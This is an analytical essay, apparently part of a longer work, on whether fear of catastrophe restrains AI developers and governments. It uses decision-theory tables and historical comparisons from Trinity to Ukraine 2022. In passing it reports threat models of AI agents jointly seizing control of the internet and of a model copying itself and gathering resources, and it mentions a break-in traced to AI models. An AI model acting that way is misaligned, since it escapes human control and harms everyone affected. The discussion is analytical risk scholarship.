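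A developer also judges one system at a time, while the survey figures cover all future AI. Suppose that companies deploy 100 powerful systems over the coming decades, and that each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Every company could correctly describe its own system as 99.9 percent safe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be about 9.5 percent.

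## Deploying with the danger in view

The third premise of the argument from ruin is that people who see the danger will hold back. In 1914 Moltke saw the danger of war and pressed for war anyway. The heads of the leading AI companies have talked about catastrophe for years while building ever more capable systems, so their conduct is hard to explain as merely underestimating the danger. They also give reasons for continuing.

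### What the heads of AI companies have said

The table draws on Fortune (2023), Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

| Speaker | Date | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" | Any bad outcome |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Any very bad outcome |
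| Elon Musk, xAI | By September 2025 | As high as 20% | "Doom", which he did not define |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | "Doom", with no number |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | "we are just sailing in unknown waters" | The speed of progress, with no number |

None of these is clearly an estimate of extinction. Axios had asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, and gave a 25 percent chance of things going very badly and a 75 percent chance of their going very well. Those figures add up to 100 percent, so the 25 percent could include anything from a lasting dictatorship to human extinction. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all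 humans'*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, says that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

The figures also differ from r, which in the decision rule is the risk an actor takes by deploying its own system. Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole, whoever builds it. He could consistently believe that the overall risk is 25 percent and that it would be higher without Anthropic. So his estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but not that he has accepted a 25 percent risk in order to release a product.

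In September 2026 the heads of three companies asked for some restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports his warning that, without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", though he did not want it to stop. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Musk also agreed with Amodei.

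This is some evidence for the third premise, since the warnings came from people with a lot to lose from a slowdown. But they were asking for the whole industry to slow down, and they would lose much less from that than from slowing down alone.

### "Someone worse would build it"

The most common reason given is that a less careful company or a hostile government would build the technology instead. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Governments can reason the same way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

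In the decision rule, the argument lowers H, the value of holding back. Suppose a company believes its system carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. Success is worth 100 to the company and a catastrophe is worth −400, so deploying is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400 = −25. With no rival, holding back is worth 0, so the company holds back.

The company might also have a rival whose system carries a 40 percent risk and whose success would be worth only 20 to the company. If the rival deploys, the company's expected value is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 400 = −148. The table shows how the company's decision depends on the chance that the rival will deploy if the company doesn't.

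| Chance that the rival deploys | H | Highest risk the company will accept | Decision at 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20% | Hold back |
| 10% | −15 | 23% | Hold back |
| 25% | −37 | 27% | Deploy |
| 50% | −74 | 35% | Deploy |
| 100% | −148 | 50% | Deploy |

Deploying becomes rational once a company puts the chance that its rival will deploy at about 17 percent. The company can therefore rationally take a one-in-four risk of catastrophe even if it thinks its rival will probably hold back.

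The calculation holds only if deploying first stops the rival, and often it won't. If both systems go into use and their risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 55 percent. Even if the company still gets the full 100 when both systems turn out safe, deploying is then worth 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 400 = −175, which is worse than leaving the field to the rival at −148. So anyone who uses this argument has to explain how going first would stop the others. Releasing a better chatbot wouldn't, and although a superintelligence might, its owner would then have the kind of power over everyone else that the company wanted to keep from anyone worse.

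The argument also depends on what each company thinks of the others. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes how distrust led to more competitors. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been sincere, but at most one of the four companies can be the safest, and each new company gave the others another rival.

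Companies that reason this way can create the race they fear. Take two companies with the values above, each of which considers itself the careful one. If each sees a 10 percent chance that the other will deploy, both hold back. If each sees a 20 percent chance, both prepare to deploy. Each then sees the other preparing, raises its estimate towards 100 percent, and concludes that it was right to worry. The small difference in initial estimates leads to opposite outcomes, even though the technology, its dangers and what the companies want are the same in both cases.

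Governments can fall into the same trap. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, but think it may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely believed. They say much of the lobbying that promotes this story comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

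### Making it safer from the inside

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's founders had realised that, if the technology was going to matter so much, "we really needed to do a good job of building it". This reasoning has some merit, because researchers can learn things from a powerful system that they can't learn from a weak one. Bostrom builds the idea into one of his models. In it, safety work makes moderate progress until the first system with general human-level ability exists, then speeds up greatly for some weeks or months while researchers study that system. Progress stays fairly fast for about a year and eventually becomes very slow. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach human-level ability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

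This gives a careful company a reason to build the system, but it also requires the company to stop just when it is closest to the prize. Amodei himself says in his January essay that the intensity of the commercial race will make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", the risks from systems that act on their own, and that he thinks only legislation can solve this. The engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes this passage and adds that companies have little financial incentive to slow down. Anthropic's own promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did lasted only until February 2026.

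A careful company also speeds up the field by joining it. Suppose safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year and the company's entry brings deployment forward by two years. Its safety methods must then cut the risk by 19 percent to make up for the lost time. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether Anthropic, for example, has made a catastrophe more or less likely.

### "It cannot be stopped"

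Häggström quotes Altman as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In his January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei similarly called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable". He also wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because the method for building it is so simple that the right data and computing power almost produce it on their own.

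Eight months later, he told CBS that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). He may have meant a more modest slowdown than the one he had dismissed in January, and he also wanted to curb China's AI development. But the change shows how much such a forecast depends on the people making it. When the heads of the leading companies say that nothing can slow the technology, they give their competitors little reason to try, whereas saying they are willing to slow down makes it more likely that someone will.

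The claim is also hard to reconcile with the belief that a careful company can make AI safer, because a company whose decisions can't change the outcome can't improve it. A defender could reply that superintelligence will certainly arrive but that its builders can still affect how safe it is. That is reasonable, but if they can affect its safety, they can also affect when it arrives, and a delay of a few years could matter a great deal.

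Bostrom makes a better case against stopping, which is that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might drive the work underground or into military programmes. It might also let better chips and algorithms accumulate, so that progress jumps dangerously when the pause ends. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and perhaps to oppose a particular one, but they don't show that a pause is impossible.

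### Lives saved, and how much risk they are worth

Amodei's father died of an illness that became far more treatable within a few years. Amodei says the death is part of why he wants AI's benefits quickly, and that he gets angry when people call him a "doomer" (Fortune, 2025). Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a successful superintelligence might save many of them.

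About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the 8 billion now alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from its first day. Counting only the lives of people alive today, waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the risk starts at 25 percent and safety work lowers it by a tenth of its current level each year, the first year of waiting removes 2.5 points, about three times the reduction needed. Waiting remains worthwhile for about eleven years, until the risk has fallen to around 8 percent. The lives AI could save are a strong reason to deploy it eventually, but at a risk of 25 percent they favor waiting, as long as the waiting makes it safer.

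Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth or longer lives. He imagines a planner who can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Going by how much Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death, he values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. The planner should keep the AI running as long as

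δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly risk, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and g is the growth rate. At first δ × v is 1% × 6, which is less than the 10% growth rate, so the planner switches the AI on. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so v rises. When v reaches 10, the planner switches the AI off.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, people become 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction is about 33 percent. If γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead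 of 1, the planner never switches the AI on in either case, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%.

In a second model, Jones assumes the whole risk comes all at once, when the planner adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for different benefits. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
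|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer life justifies a large one. A person who dies of cancer and a person who dies in an AI catastrophe both lose their remaining years, so the two dangers trade off directly in the model. Amodei's appeal to medicine is therefore much stronger than an appeal to economic growth.

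Jones leaves out several things that would make the planner more careful. In the model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and the planner cannot make the AI safer by waiting. Jones says such calculations apply once further delay can no longer lower the risk, and no AI company has shown that it has reached that point.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, since the risks add up. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

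### What the decision-maker stands to gain

Jones's planner counts everybody's gains and losses equally, but the head of a company doesn't have to. Suppose a catastrophe would kill both an ordinary person and the head of the winning company, a loss of 100 to each. Success is worth 25 to the ordinary person, from better medicine and cheaper goods. The head of the company gets the same 25 plus another 75 from wealth, power and a place in history. Under the decision rule, the ordinary person will accept a risk of up to 20 percent and the head of the company up to 50 percent. If the head of the company would also lose their position by holding back, so that H is −20, their limit rises to 60 percent.

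At a risk of 30 percent, the head of the company gains 40 on average by deploying, while each of eight billion other people loses 12.5. The head of the company also risks death, but fear of it does not protect everyone else.

Money is probably not the main reason. In Jones's model, rich people should be less willing to gamble their lives for more consumption, and the heads of AI companies are mostly very rich. But wealth doesn't satisfy curiosity or a wish for fame or power in the same way. In July 2025 Musk said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, and would at least like to be alive to see it happen. It would be unfair to treat this passing remark as a considered policy, but it suggests that a person can find some value in witnessing even a bad outcome. Most of the people who would suffer that outcome would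 not see the same value in it.

Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient normally decides about their own operation. Häggström considers whether AI companies need everyone's informed consent, and concludes that giving each person a veto would block nearly every large project. He argues instead for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, though no country has held such an election.

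### The Trinity test

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb also had to consider whether it might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse too. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

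Hans Bethe soon found strong reasons to think that a nuclear bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would radiate. Where they lacked measurements, they made assumptions that favoured ignition, such as a very high rate of fusion when nuclei collided. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable" in their last sentence, which Häggström quotes.

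Häggström presents the test as having gone ahead despite this remaining doubt, but the report is dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Although it drew on wartime work, its last sentence is not good evidence of how worried the physicists were on the day. Most seem to have thought the question settled. Shortly before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. But some fear remained. James Conant, another of the project's leaders, recorded that when he saw the flash he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

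The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and wrote in a 1959 article that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than three in a million. By her account, the calculations put it slightly lower. The story is now well known, but Bethe rejected it in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible and that there had never been any such probability. The evidence mostly favours Bethe. The 1946 report compares energy gained with energy lost and doesn't produce a probability. Compton's memoir gives no number and describes a stricter standard. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have used the figure to convey how small he thought the danger was.

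The project's leaders went ahead because they believed the bomb could not ignite the air and because they had urgent reasons to test it. The plutonium bomb had a new and complicated design that might not work. The war with Japan continued, and President Truman wanted the result for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which began the day after the test. But the main reason for starting the project had been the fear of a German bomb, and Germany had surrendered in May. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to building one. Nearly all his colleagues, who had joined because someone worse might get the bomb first, carried on after that danger had gone.

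The Trinity scientists thought the risk of ruin was negligible and were right, so the test is not a case of people accepting a serious risk. If Compton's memoir is accurate, the episode even supports the third premise, because he was willing to give up the bomb while he still feared that Germany might build one. The decision was weak because the people who wanted the bomb also judged whether it was safe, using a calculation that might have contained a mistake. Nuclear physicists later did make a serious mistake when they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the hydrogen bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo test exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6.

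The limit of three in a million is a useful comparison even if Compton never named it. If only one in a hundred of the outcomes in Amodei's 25 percent meant extinction, the chance of extinction would be 0.25 percent, more than 800 times that limit. AI developers also have less to base a judgment on than the physicists, who could compare two rates of energy flow. Häggström points out that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway, with only a limited set of tests and no theory from which to work out what the tests had missed.

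## Cases where fear of ruin did and did not restrain governments

The outbreak of war in 1914 suits anyone who doubts the argument from ruin, because governments went ahead and the result was terrible. Someone defending the argument would point out that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and that the armies that fought in Europe from 1939 to 1945 left nearly all their poison gas in storage. A fair test has to include such successes as well as more failures, and compare them all on the same points: whether the forecast of ruin was right, whether leaders believed it, what they expected from holding back, and what they did.

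### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Leaders had unusually good evidence of what nuclear weapons do. Two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and within ten years the largest bombs were about a thousand times as powerful. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so the forecast that it would ruin both is untested, but leaders in Washington and Moscow believed it. Restraint was also tolerable because, for most of the Cold War, neither country expected to lose its independence by leaving its weapons unused.

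Deterrence is the explanation closest to the argument from ruin. A government that fires first at a nuclear power expects missiles in return, perhaps within the hour. This explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, but less well why they accepted failure against enemies without nuclear weapons, as the Americans did in Vietnam and the Soviets in Afghanistan.

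Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that moral revulsion made first use almost unthinkable for American leaders. But the taboo may be weaker than the long record of non-use suggests. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war in which a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and save about 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve of the strike. Presidents may feel differently, since they would have to give the order.

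Luck also played a part in the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied, shouting that they would all die but would sink the enemy. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, helped calm him down. Witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing, but if Orlov is right, the prospect of his own death did not deter him from preparing to fire.

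The hawks and doves among Kennedy's advisers both feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, but they disagreed about how much risk to take. According to an account quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the hawks wanted the option most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster. The doves wanted the option with the smallest risk of nuclear catastrophe, even if it made the missiles more likely to stay.

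The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it is compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year, the world would still have had a 44 percent chance of getting through all 81 years without one. At 3 percent a year, it would have had about an 8 percent chance.

Fear of ruin did little to stop governments from building nuclear weapons. Leaders who were afraid to use them also feared that a rival would have better ones. The world's stockpile grew from a handful in 1945 to about 70,000 in 1986, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 2,000 test explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile and made the missiles more accurate, which improved their chances of destroying the other side's missiles on the ground. By American estimates,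 China's arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024.

### Gas in the Second World War

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and many people expected bombers to drop it on cities in the next one. Britain had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the time war began. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its production, and the main European powers built up large stocks.

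Fear of retaliation probably explains most of the restraint. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, against armies that could not retaliate with gas. Moral objections to gas can hardly explain why Germany's leaders kept it off the battlefield, since they murdered millions of people in gas chambers. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military planners to consider gas attacks on German cities. They advised against it because Germany would retaliate and gas would hinder the Allied armies in France, and he gave up the idea with obvious annoyance.

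German leaders may have held back from using nerve agents partly because they overestimated the Allies' ability to retaliate. Germany had secretly developed tabun, a nerve agent much deadlier than any gas the Allies had, and made about 12,000 tons of it. According to Jonathan Tucker's *War of Nerves* (2006), the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make more nerve agent than Germany could. The Allies had none, though they could have retaliated with older gases. If Ambros had known this, Hitler might have been more willing to use tabun.

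By early 1945 Hitler had almost nothing left to lose, but Germany still did not use its poison gas. Germany was short of the aircraft and fuel needed to deliver the gas, and the Allies could have gassed German cities almost at will.

### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Dean Acheson, an American official who helped turn a freeze on Japanese assets into an oil embargo in 1941, thought "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Japan attacked anyway, and he was right about the disaster. About three million Japanese died in the wars of 1937 to 1945, and Japan lost its entire empire.

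Japan's leaders had heard much the same from their own experts. According to Friar Musings' blog post *Momentum to War* (2026), the Total War Research Institute, a group of officials, officers and economists under the prime minister's office, concluded in late August 1941 that Japan would lose a war with the United States. The War Ministry and army intelligence had made similar estimates, according to the same post. Wada's *Japanese Perspective of Total War* gives some of the figures behind this pessimism. The United States produced ten times as much steel as Japan. Japan supplied only 7 percent of its own iron ore and oil, and none of its rubber or bauxite, the raw material for aircraft aluminium. It had enough oil for about two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said it was impossible to plan the war after the third year.

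But these leaders also expected peace to be ruinous. The army and navy had judged that moving troops into southern Indochina in July 1941 would not provoke a decisive confrontation. The United States responded by cutting off oil, and wanted Japan to leave both Indochina and China. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it waited. In late 1941 the Japanese fleet had 70 percent of the American fleet's tonnage, and planners expected this to fall to 30 percent by 1944. Like the German generals in 1914, they concluded that if war had to come, it should come soon. Nagano argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or gave in, and therefore had to fight.

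Japan's leaders had some hope of success. A November 1941 plan was to seize south-east Asia, live off its oil and rubber, and defeat China and Britain with German and Italian help, so that the United States would lose the will to continue. Wada points out that they had not coordinated this with Germany or Italy. They were confident of winning the first battles and came to believe those victories could somehow decide the war. So they accepted a large risk of ruin, but also underrated it.

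Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, explains Japan's decision for war with prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Kobayashi calls the decision inevitable because the army could not accept withdrawal from China. This seems too strong, because Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe, Tojo's predecessor, tried to arrange a meeting with Roosevelt, though it never took place. According to Moriyama's *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, Konoe planned to reach a compromise there and have the emperor order its opponents to accept it.

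Konoe needed the emperor because a prime minister could not overrule his colleagues. One minister's refusal could bring down a cabinet, and Moriyama describes policy papers that combined contradictory aims so that nobody would object. The army left the navy to judge whether Japan could beat the United States, and the navy would not say plainly that Japan couldn't. In *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941*, Kingston says that very few leaders wanted the war but nobody was willing to step in and prevent it.

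The leaders' worst mistake was believing that Japan could not prosper without an empire. That belief did as much to cause the war as any belief about the war itself. Japan lost its empire in 1945, and by the end of the 1960s it had the largest economy in the capitalist world after the United States. Nobody could have counted on this in 1941, because Japan grew rich under American protection and in a more open trading system than existed then.

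### Two decisions about biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, warning of the weapons' "potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States gave up little by doing so, because it already had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons would mostly have helped poorer countries to threaten it.

Soviet leaders, by contrast, approved a massive expansion of their own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing a treaty that banned such weapons, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain's draft of the treaty had provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them. The Soviet programme came to include 40 to 50 sites, some nominally civilian. Its reserve factories could have made thousands of tons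 of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme ever.

The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Leitenberg writes that a small group of senior scientists, generals and defence officials kept the programme going. Mikhail Gorbachev knew that it existed, although his officers regularly lied to him. He denied its existence to Western leaders, who pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991 to close it down.

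It is harder to say what Soviet leaders expected from holding back. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, connects the build-up with new genetic engineering techniques, which promised much more powerful weapons. The leaders may also have suspected the Americans of cheating. American agencies encouraged this suspicion after 1969 by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued, but stopped in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision.

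The Soviet Union is not known to have used biological weapons in the Cold War. Its leaders may have feared the consequences of a biological attack as much as Nixon did, but they still prepared to launch one.

### The invasion of Ukraine in 2022

In the winter of 2021–22, as Russia gathered troops near Ukraine, many analysts argued that fear of ruin would deter it from invading. Driedger and Polianskii (2023) surveyed expert forecasts from that winter in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*. Most called a full-scale invasion improbable, and many gave the enormous harm to Russia as the reason. Driedger and Polianskii had thought much the same. One report listed the risks Putin would face and concluded from them that he was "very unlikely to launch an invasion".

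Three weeks into the war, The Moscow Times' *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict With Ukraine Would Never Happen* (2022) pointed out that the experts had been wrong about the invasion but right about its consequences. This is true of sanctions, isolation and heavy losses, but CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* criticises the expert community for grossly overestimating the Russian army and expecting a quick victory. The American government warned publicly for months that Russia might invade, but its officials then wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

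Driedger and Polianskii give two main reasons for Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. His government had become steadily more willing to take risks since the mid-2000s, and it was too sure of what would happen. The government left large reserves in Western institutions, which froze them, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. CSIS's *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* argues that we should judge the decision by what people knew at the time, and that by this standard it was rational but risky. If Putin expected to take Kyiv quickly and face weak sanctions, he was not choosing the ruin that analysts had in mind.

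Not everyone expected Russia to hold back from attacking Ukraine. Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention* reports a poll of scholars just before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022) covers a similar poll before the 2022 invasion. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) records the combined forecast of an online community, and Euronews' *Ukraine crisis majorities across EU think Russia will invade Ukraine this year* (2022) reports what the European public expected. *Norske eksperters prediksjoner om krigen i Ukraina* (Wicken and Beadle, 2024) collects what the ten experts cited most by the Norwegian media had predicted.

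| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 905 international relations scholars | 24–27 February 2014 | Russian forces intervene in Ukraine | 14% said yes |
| 378 American international relations scholars | December 2021 to January 2022 | Russia uses new military force in Ukraine within a year | 56% yes, 20% no, 24% didn't know |
| Metaculus community | 12 December 2021 | Russia invades | 35% chance |
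| Metaculus community | 18 January 2022 | Russia invades | 52% chance |
| Metaculus community | 22 February 2022 | Russia invades | 89% chance |
| Public in seven EU countries | Late January 2022 | Russia invades in 2022 | A majority said yes in six of the seven |
| Ten experts in Norwegian media | Before the invasion | Full-scale invasion | Two expected it, two called it possible, six thought it unlikely |

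The scholars' forecasts were more accurate in 2022 than in 2014, but Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* points out that the later poll did not ask about a full-scale invasion, so someone who expected only a small operation in the east would also have answered yes. Public statements are not always honest forecasts either. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that Ukraine's defence minister said three days before the invasion that an attack was not imminent, and he had good reason to avoid a panic.

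The Norwegian study also suggests why experts keep expecting restraint. Their predictions about the war as a whole were right 81 percent of the time, but a forecaster who always predicted "no change" would have been right 80 percent of the time. They scored 48 percent on whether Russia would invade and how the invasion would unfold. Hendrix and colleagues asked other scholars whether China would use force against Taiwan within a year, and 69 percent correctly said no. Most threatened wars don't happen, so someone who relies on the argument from ruin will usually be right, whether or not fear of ruin prevented the war.

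### What seems to separate the cases

The table compares the cases on conditions that might plausibly help fear of ruin to restrain a government.

| Case | Expected ruin | Prospect of holding back | Who decided | Knowledge of rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons since 1945 | Within hours, near certain against a nuclear rival | Mostly tolerable | A few leaders, and some officers | Good on weapons from the 1960s | No use in war |
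| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Within days, very likely | Defeat, for Germany near the end | A few leaders | Poor | No large-scale battlefield use |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Slow and uncertain | Tolerable | One president | Poor | Restraint |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1971 | Slow and uncertain | Unclear | A small group | Poor | Expansion |
| Japan, 1941 | Over years, likely | Intolerable to its leaders | A small group with vetoes | Good on industry, poor on intentions | War |
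| Ukraine, 2022 | Over months or years, disputed | Probably intolerable to Putin | One president and a few advisers | Good on sanctions so far, poor on resolve | War |

The most important condition for restraint seems to be that ruin would be quick and nearly certain. A leader who expects retaliation within hours has little reason to hope to avoid it, whereas Japan's leaders could imagine that the Americans would tire of the war first. It also matters that people can see the harm and trace it to the act. Everyone would know who had fired a missile, but the Soviet government could pass off an anthrax leak as food poisoning.

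A government is also more likely to hold back when the status quo is tolerable. Nixon gave up biological weapons, although the danger was distant, because he lost almost nothing by doing so. But German restraint in 1945 shows that a government can hold back even when its prospects are terrible.

The number of decision-makers was small in all six cases, so it does not explain the difference between the successes and the failures. It may matter more whether one person can act without the others. On B-59, it was fortunate that the captain was not alone. But in Tokyo, several people had to agree, and their vetoes made it harder to retreat.

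Observing a rival helps a government only if it interprets the evidence correctly. In 1941, American officials were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. Moriyama shows that in two of them Japan politely refused Germany's request to join the war against the Soviet Union. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took them as proof that Japan and Germany were working together to deceive the United States.

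### How AI compares

The danger from AI is mostly unlike the danger from a nuclear attack. A system might run for months or years before it caused a catastrophe, if it ever did, and most experts put the chance well below 50%. No AI disaster has shown what the worst case looks like, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Some AI accidents, however, have been easy to see and trace. The break-in of July 2026 was traced to OpenAI's models, and the company stopped part of its training. A larger accident that people survived might persuade leaders who doubt the danger, although Sverdlovsk is a reason not to rely on this.

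Optimists have a better argument in that the United States and China, with their nuclear weapons and large economies, could remain secure for years without superintelligence. Neither is running out of a vital resource, as Japan was running out of oil. But Japan's deadline for war came partly from a forecast about the American fleet. A government that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent dominance can set itself a similar deadline.

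Only a few companies can build the most capable systems today, which should make an agreement easier to reach. This may not last, because thieves can copy a model's files far more easily than they can steal a warhead.

Some Soviet biological laboratories looked like civilian ones, just as a data centre used for dangerous work can look like any other. A senior scientist revealed a great deal about the secret Soviet programme when he defected in 1989, nearly 18 years after its expansion began. Information leaks from AI companies much more easily because their employees move to competitors, talk to journalists and publish research. A company would probably not be able to hide a programme of that size for as long, though a government could keep its project more secret.

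The nuclear record is also less reassuring for AI because governments could build nuclear weapons and deter enemies without using them. An AI system is of little use until someone runs it, and running it inside the company that built it already counts as deployment. If governments and companies build as much AI as they can and rely on restraint at the last step, as the nuclear powers did with their arsenals, they may already have deployed it by the time they try to hold back.

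### How much six cases can prove

One clear failure of restraint refutes the claim that governments never do what will ruin them, but six chosen cases can't show how often they do it or how likely they are to do it with AI. Historians write far more about wars that happened than about wars that cabinets considered and rejected, so a list of famous cases probably contains too many failures of restraint.

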